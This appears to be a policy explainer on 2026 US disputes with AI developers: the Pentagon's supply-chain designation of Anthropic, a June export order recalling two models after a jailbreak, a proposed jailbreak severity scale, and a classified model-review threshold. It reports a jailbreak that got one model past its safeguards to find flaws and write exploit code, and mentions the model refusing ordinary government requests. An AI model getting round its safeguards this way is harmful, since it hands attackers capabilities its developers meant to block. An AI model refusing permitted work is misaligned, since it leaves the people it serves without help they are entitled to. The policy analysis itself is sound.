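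In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held for the D.C. Circuit majority that a supplier that trains restrictions into its models, as Anthropic does, "manipulates" the product's design and operation. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to an Associated Press report on myMotherLode, but held that the legal question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

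The majority's factual reasoning is open to more doubt. It relied on occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. The example in Lin's record is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The two contractual limits on Claude's military use were not technically enforced, but the majority was concerned about what Anthropic might do next. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's view that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". On this view, a future Claude might have the contract's limits built in, and a defence system that depended on it might "fail to engage". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)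 notes that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

### Why the judges disagreed about retaliation

The differences in wording between the two laws explain why one designation could be blocked and the other left in place. The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the wording does not account for, because the First Amendment applies equally to both designations and the courts considered much the same events.

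The majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, not because of its advocacy. Its reasoning, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces at length, relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a large contract anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic finally refused the term.

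Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. Anthropic's limits had been in its contracts for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and the private talks stayed polite. What changed in early 2026 was that the dispute became public. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric".

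The two causes are difficult to separate because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal to sign and a public criticism. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier supports the majority's view, since Anthropic could have met it simply by signing. The memo and the extraordinary scope of the February orders support Lin's. A reasonable reading is that Anthropic would have lost its Pentagon business for the refusal alone, and that the publicity made the punishment much larger. Both courts would then be partly right, as the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the narrower measure.

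### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law did not authorise the designation at all, so she did not reach the free-speech question. The law lists sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions before "otherwise manipulate". Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list based on the specific items before it, and Henderson concluded that "manipulate" must mean something subversive or deceptive. MeriTalk quotes her description of the choice a contractor would now face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

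The majority answered that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition and does not always imply bad intent. Dictionaries support that reading of the word, but it covers a great deal of ordinary commerce. National Law Review points out that an online software provider that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and that any developer who can send out updates could "manipulate" a product. The Pentagon must still find in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. After this ruling, those findings are a supplier's main protection, and the court accepted them here with little resistance.

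The ruling is especially awkward for behaviour red lines. Every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, including those for help with biological weapons, so each "manipulates" its models in the majority's sense. OpenAI's promise to keep its safety systems running for the Pentagon may give it more day-to-day control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon's opinion of a company's safeguards therefore determines whether they count as a feature or a security risk. A supplier that wants to avoid trouble has a reason to keep its limits vague, or to match them to what the Pentagon already intends to do.

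Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably before all its active judges. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's argument that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor". The petition also raises the lack of notice before the designation and the evidence of retaliation. Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the petition. The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with National Law Review's examples.

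In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December, the court had not announced a decision.

In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. The Pentagon can continue to remove Claude, and contractors may not use it in their work for the department. Contractors are unsure how far this restriction goes, such as whether it covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and is only remotely connected to a military contract. National Law Review expects some firms to drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. Other federal agencies may use Claude because Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban. Anthropic's relations with the government remained unsettled after the spring, and in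 June a separate export order took two of its newest models offline.

### Who should write the limits

In June 2026, the White House also addressed suppliers' power to disable or change AI systems, in a clause of the presidential national security memorandum NSPM-11. Michael's memo described the same danger, and the concern is legitimate because no army should depend on software that a company can switch off remotely.

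But a rule against remote interference would not settle the dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had no remote switch for Claude Gov, so it could have accepted such a rule and still kept both contract limits. It is harder to decide what counts as a change. If the word covers only tampering with a system already in use, suppliers can still decide how to train the next model. If it also covers training, as "manipulate" does in the D.C. Circuit's reading, a supplier might need the government's consent to make a new model more cautious than the last.

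The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, supported Anthropic in court but thinks Congress should set these limits, rather than a company's contract. Otherwise, people's privacy would depend on private negotiations between a few executives and officials, and either side could give way at any time. A statute would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching from Anthropic to OpenAI. It would also be public, and courts could enforce it.

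The EFF's proposal fits the Pentagon's own argument well. If elected representatives should decide what the military may do with AI, Congress has a better claim to do so than either Hegseth or Amodei. And if Congress banned AI-driven mass surveillance, every "all lawful uses" contract would exclude it without renegotiation, because it would no longer be lawful.

Congress has not passed such a ban, and the technology is moving faster than Congress usually does. A statute might also contain a national-security exception as wide as the one in the EU's AI Act, which would exempt the uses in dispute. Secrecy would make breaches hard to challenge. Anthropic's limits were a poor substitute for legislation, but no such legislation existed in February 2026.

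## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Three months after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Officials believed a jailbreak had made one of them dangerous. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone on 12 June 2026 and brought them back on 1 July. No published rule specified how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act, so Anthropic could not have known the limit in advance.

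### From release to recall in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had used. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

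Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Politico's White House sources said that officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn but Dario Amodei refused, arguing that the flaws were limited and that no company can make a model fully immune, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*.

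At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that he did mention possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day, but its other models stayed online.

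The government relaxed the order in two steps. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies. His letter did not mention Fable 5, so for a few days the government allowed the version with fewer safeguards while still blocking the one with more. That makes sense if the government was worried about who could use the model, since Mythos 5 went only to approved institutions. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

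### How a rule about foreigners cut off Americans too

The legal tool was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* says the letter was based on a 2018 law on exports of emerging technologies and a regulation that the department normally uses to keep civilian technology from foreign military intelligence.

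US export law also applies inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to an Indian colleague, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". The June order therefore applied to foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Without a licence, Anthropic's foreign researchers could not lawfully use Mythos 5 until 26 June, or Fable 5, whose safeguards the company was trying to fix, until 30 June.

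The order did not bar Americans from using Fable 5, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Shutting the models down was therefore the only safe way to comply. An Ohio internet address doesn't reveal the user's citizenship, and many people never log in to Anthropic because they use Claude through their employer's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a deemed export could occur whenever a foreign employee used such a tool or a company's system automatically sent requests to the model. If Anthropic had 100 million foreign users and a rushed nationality check wrongly admitted one in 1,000, it would have made 100,000 unlicensed exports, each possibly an offence.

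The breadth of the shutdown hurt people the government had no reason to suspect. Just Security reports that many allied governments were already using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". The order made a vendor cut off allied governments a week after the White House had declared in NSPM-11 that no vendor should be able to cut off an AI system the US military depends on.

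Lawyers also doubted that the order was lawful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had never before applied export controls to AI models and access to them. Someone in Paris who sends Fable 5 a question receives text, while the model stays in a data centre. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it unsettled whether the company has then "exported" anything. The government's reading has some logic, because a foreign spy with unlimited use of a hacking model has little need for a copy. But the same reading would let the Commerce Department require licences for foreign access to almost any online service it considered sensitive. Anthropic complied, and the controls ended after 18 days, before a court had ruled on the government's reading.

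Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau in Lutnick's department, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Officials described the finding as a jailbreak, reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", that gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). If they were right, anyone with an account could have used a hacking tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Officials had reason to take that possibility seriously. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* calls the jailbreak trivial, but also cites a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had seen Mythos break into classified systems within hours.

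Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that this was a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that unlocks a particular task rather than a wide range of forbidden behaviour. It said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds would, if the same standard applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments".

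Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested the claim about other models. It reported that models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It also tested eight models on the one piece of exploit code, and all eight could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model.

These results are good evidence that the material in Amazon's report was not dangerous in itself, but they are weaker evidence about the technique, because a prompt that gets a model to find an easy flaw might also get it to find a hard one. Comparing models on the easy flaws cannot rule this out. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but outsiders know the finding mainly from Anthropic's own account.

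Part of the disagreement came from how Anthropic sets its safeguards. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers that filter Fable 5's conversations to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the "safety margin". A user who gets past the classifiers may therefore obtain only something that Anthropic would have been willing to allow. Anthropic said the Amazon finding was such a case.

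The exploit code fits that description less well. In a later post about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic listed exploit development as "high-risk dual use", a category it intends to block. It also said it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that standard, Fable 5 did something it was not supposed to do, even if far weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had not mentioned the exploit code in its statement of 12 June.

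Other evidence on Fable 5's safeguards is mixed. Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours on them before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the June changes, and according to Anthropic, its researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had treated the safeguards as inadequate.

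### The missing line

CNAS also reports that in April the same British institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. That model was still publicly available in June. The government might have had a good reason to treat the two cases differently, since GPT-5.5 was less capable at hacking and a jailbreak can only unlock abilities a model already has. But it had never published a rule that would have let anyone work this out.

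The order had a decision-maker, Lutnick, and a severe consequence, but it lacked almost everything else needed to apply a red line. The laws he cited concern technology that might reach foreign military intelligence, which could describe any strong model. They don't specify how much a jailbreak must reveal, how many people must be able to use it, or how its results should compare with those of other models. Anthropic wrote afterwards that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". Politico's White House sources said both sides had agreed that the government lacked clear tools for assessing such incidents.

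An emergency power can be useful without a precise threshold. If officials sincerely believed that the public had access to a Mythos-level hacking tool, spending months drafting a standard first would have been reckless. But they could still have put their evidence in writing, or had CAISI repeat the test over a weekend. Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but argued that it should rest on a statute and a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, Amodei had publicly called for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models.

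### What Anthropic gave in return

Lutnick listed three undertakings in his letter of 30 June, which Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes. Anthropic agreed to:

- look for security risks in the models and deal with them
- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models
- tell the government about any malicious activity

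The second undertaking goes well beyond the Amazon finding because it covers models that did not yet exist. The word "releases" could also mean anything from giving notice to asking permission. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick had used the same phrase on 26 June "without elaborating".

Anthropic published its own, more detailed commitments. It will give government testers early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard.

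The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so programmers are now inconvenienced to prevent behaviour that Anthropic considered routine defensive work.

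It is unclear which of these steps satisfied the government. Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models when he announced the withdrawal, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is the export-control term for technology ending up with the wrong people. Semafor had reported that officials were also worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern could explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was never on general release. A jailbreak of Fable 5 was no reason to take Mythos away from vetted partners who already had a version with fewer safeguards. The government may have had two concerns from the start and discussed only one publicly.

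### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates jailbreaks that help with hacking. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The five levels run from none (CJS-0) through low, medium and high to critical (CJS-4), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

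An assessor scores a jailbreak on four factors. The first two concern what an attacker gains, and the other two concern how soon the jailbreak could cause real-world harm.

| Factor | Low score | High score | What is known of the Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond the tools attackers already have | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | None, according to Anthropic; Mythos-level, according to the government |
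| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack | Several vulnerabilities and one exploit; wider use unknown |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | The prompting seems to have been simple; the effort needed for a real attack is unknown |
| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public | Confidential at first, then widely reported |

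The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has no quick fix or is more dangerous when combined with another, but they may not lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Capability gain measures whether the model's answers would help an expert hacker or only a beginner, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models an attacker needs. A jailbreak that takes a specialist weeks of prompting but then produces expert attacks would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

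No official score for the Amazon finding seems to be public. On Anthropic's evidence it would be CJS-0, because other models could do everything in the report. If the government was right about Mythos-level capabilities, the finding would score at or near the top for capability gain, and the technique's apparent simplicity would raise the total further. Whether the finding is trivial or serious therefore depends on whether the technique gave access to Mythos-level capabilities, which the two sides were already disputing in June.

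Even so, the scale would have been useful then, because it would have shown both sides that the most important experiment was to test whether the technique could get Fable 5 to find flaws that weaker models miss. An independent laboratory with access to the model could probably have run it in a few days.

Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. But the draft CJS scale does not specify the level at which a government should recall a model, or whose score counts when a company and a government disagree. CNAS, which published its own proposal a few days before Anthropic's, tried to address both questions. It would have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and match the response to the risk, from a patch to identity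 checks on users to a complete shutdown. CNAS would also consider whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long autonomous task, which the CJS scale does not treat as a separate factor.

### Who wrote it, and what it compares with

Techzine accused Anthropic of "bidding to author a rulebook" for the whole industry. The companies drafting the scale sell the models it will rate, so they have an interest in a scale on which most jailbreaks look minor. Amazon's involvement is a partial check, since its researchers reported the problem, but Amazon also sells access to Claude through its cloud service. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies and national laboratories, rather than companies, set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities.

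Anthropic responds that the scale is an early draft, open to criticism from anyone, and that strong regulation should eventually make such rules law for all developers. Who scores jailbreaks matters more than who drafted the scale. If only the developer can run the tests for capability gain, it can decide the outcome with that one factor. A company cannot easily pass off a serious jailbreak as minor if CAISI can score it independently and publish the result.

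A harder problem is that the baseline moves, because assessors measure capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe. The same jailbreak, producing the same model behaviour, would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

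This is plainly right for a single old vulnerability, but it causes trouble when the new tools are other AI models. Suppose a jailbreak of Fable 5 rates CJS-3 in June because no other public model can do what it unlocks. In September a competitor releases a model that does the same things with no safeguards. The jailbreak drops to CJS-0, although attackers are now better off than they were in June. OpenAI and Anthropic partly avoid this ratchet in their own frameworks by comparing models with the tools of a fixed year. Fable 5's safeguards also have a moving baseline. Anthropic aims to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, so it blocks less as those models improve.

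Anthropic replies that blocking what everyone can already do would burden defenders and hardly slow attackers. This is a sound argument about whether to recall one model, because switching off Fable 5 does not stop anyone from finding the same flaw with Kimi K2.7. But it does not help a government decide whether hacking with AI in general has become too dangerous. That would require a second score, which compares what models can do now with what they could do on a fixed date.

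Low scores for narrow jailbreaks are also open to doubt. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that a limited jailbreak in a high-risk field can still be dangerous. An attacker who wants to break into one kind of bank software needs only the jailbreak that works for that software. The CJS scale allows for this by letting assessors raise a score, which brings back some of the discretion that a scale is supposed to reduce.

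### Who uses the scale now

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, the closest thing to adoption of Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls it "strikingly similar" to the draft, though the publication could not confirm that Anthropic contributed. The Forum uses much the same four factors, scores each from zero to three, and also allows the baseline to change. It stresses that a jailbreak rated zero may still be harmful, but that ordinary security procedures should deal with it.

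The Forum gives the top score for capability gain to a jailbreak that makes a model about as capable as it would be without safeguards. Officials made nearly that claim about Fable 5 in June, since Mythos 5 is the same model with some of its safeguards removed. CAISI could have tested the claim under the Forum's standard by giving the jailbroken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same tasks and comparing the results.

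The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. In October, three US agencies, including the NSA, recommended severity scores for incidents in which an AI agent goes beyond its instructions during training or testing, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). Their definition excludes actions that an attacker tricks a model into taking, so it would not cover most jailbreaks. No government appears to have adopted either jailbreak scale or announced a score at which it would order another recall.

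## The classified threshold for US review of new models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The order was supposed to give the government a routine way to check new models. It directs security agencies to set a threshold for hacking ability and invites companies to submit models that reach it. Because the threshold is classified, a developer may not know where it is set until the NSA says that its model has crossed it.

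A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", which the government would like to examine before most other people get access to it. The order does not forbid anyone to release such a model, so the threshold triggers a review but is not itself a red line. Critics, however, doubt that companies are free to ignore the review's findings.

### What the order says

Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, gave the agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

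- The agencies develop a classified benchmark, or set of tests, for "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the threshold for a covered frontier model.
- The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director.
- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
- If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
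- The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The second step is ambiguous. Grammatically, "such a determination" refers to where the threshold lies, but commentators generally take it to cover rulings on individual models too. On that reading, one official both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outsider to catch mistakes, an objection raised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

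The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. If a developer gives the NSA a model on 1 March and trusted partners get it on 31 March, the order does not limit how long the public then waits. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a draft allowed 90 days and that an early version would have made the vetting mandatory.

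The order's final text rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute authorizing it. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue under it.

The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall below it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps, such as major developers declining to take part or 30 days being too short to find the risks.

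### What companies heard in August

On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had completed the framework by the deadline. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so observers expected to read it. But the official said the administration would not "broadcast" things "to everyone" just because they were unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

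The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) relied on people briefed on the meetings for most of what outsiders know about its contents:

- A covered model is closed (the developer keeps the weights to itself), has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions.
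- During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access.
- Companies should submit models that are as close to release as possible.
- Officials from several agencies, not a single office, carry out the review.

The limit on employees could be significant because developers often use new models internally long before releasing them, and most rules on AI overlook this. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, took the limit to mean that a company's own staff might lose access to their model during a review. But a review that begins when a model is nearly ready for launch would come after much of the internal use.

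The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on security grounds. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and no government can recall the copies. A check before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one, which the developer can still switch off. Under the reported text, nothing in the framework should restrict open models after their release. According to Nolan, companies that work with open models are unsure whether they could submit one for review.

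The administration has a practical reason for excluding open models. Many of the best are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to volunteer for an NSA review. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Hoefer is right about those models, which Moonshot and Alibaba make, but his point does not explain why American open models should be exempt too.

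### What has come out since

The framework remains secret. In September, Stan (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*) reported that a coalition from left and right wanted it published. In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The White House had signed a separate, one-page accord with six AI companies in late September.

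The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release products and which customers get them. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small news site's summary of the government's letter, lists what they contain:

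- a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, naming the partners whom officials had cleared for early access to a covered model

The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption. That fits badly with the official's remark in August, unless the framework has classified passages or officials classified it later. The messages also show that officials were already clearing partners for covered models on 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework that was supposed to set out the process.

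The results of reviews, like the rules, are hard to obtain. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review or even say that it took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to disclose that the company had submitted Astra, the model it rated Critical for hacking, and called the process "productive". Outsiders do not know how long the review took, what it found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. They could previously also learn about models from public reports by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, but officials told it in June to pause them, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

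### GPT-5.6 and the missing clock

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through this kind of review before the framework existed. OpenAI had planned an ordinary public launch, but on 26 June it released the model only to "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", according to its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organisations.

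OpenAI's description of the process as sharing names and getting feedback understates the government's role. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that officials had to clear the customers first. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the criteria customers had to meet were unclear.

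No one published the level of hacking ability that had prompted the request, either. OpenAI rated the strongest version, Sol, below its Critical threshold. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with building blocks for an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. Officials may have had a lower threshold, better tests, or no threshold.

CAISI carried out more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. A White House official quoted in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) objected to the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted."

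The order's 30-day limit does not establish how long OpenAI's wait could have lasted. Under the order, the government's review period ends when trusted partners receive the model. OpenAI's partners received GPT-5.6 on 26 June, so on a literal reading the review should have finished the day OpenAI's wait began. If the 30 days started on 26 June instead, the government had until 26 July. If they started when OpenAI first showed officials the model, only OpenAI and the officials know the date. There was also no rule on whether OpenAI could launch the model once the time ran out.

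The White House is right that OpenAI could legally have launched at any point, and OpenAI suffered no visible penalty for complaining publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default". But OpenAI made its decision two weeks after the Commerce Department used Fable 5 to show that it could take a model off the market in an afternoon. A company in that position would probably agree to a short delay whatever the order said about licences.

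Critics with different politics have said the result amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns of favouritism, giving a hypothetical example in which officials approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while secretly rejecting the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but without published criteria, a rejected organisation would have trouble showing that it had.

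### Public triggers with secret tests behind them

A government can tell companies when a review applies without revealing how it tests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computing hardware, so companies could work out their obligations while its assessment methods stayed classified.

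Key length suits this purpose well. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A spy agency that can try every 50-bit key in a day would need 1,024 days, or nearly three years, to try every 60-bit key. Engineers set the key length when they design the product, anyone can check it, and it directly affects the government's main worry, whether its agencies will still be able to read the messages. A published limit may give foreigners a hint of what those agencies can break, but it does not reveal their methods.

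The measure usually proposed for AI thresholds is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The figure is ten times higher, 10²⁶, in an earlier US federal rule, California's vetoed SB 1047 and the draft federal Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

Developers can estimate compute before they start training. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is three times the EU figure and less than a third of the American one. Compute on this scale also requires expensive hardware that is difficult to hide.

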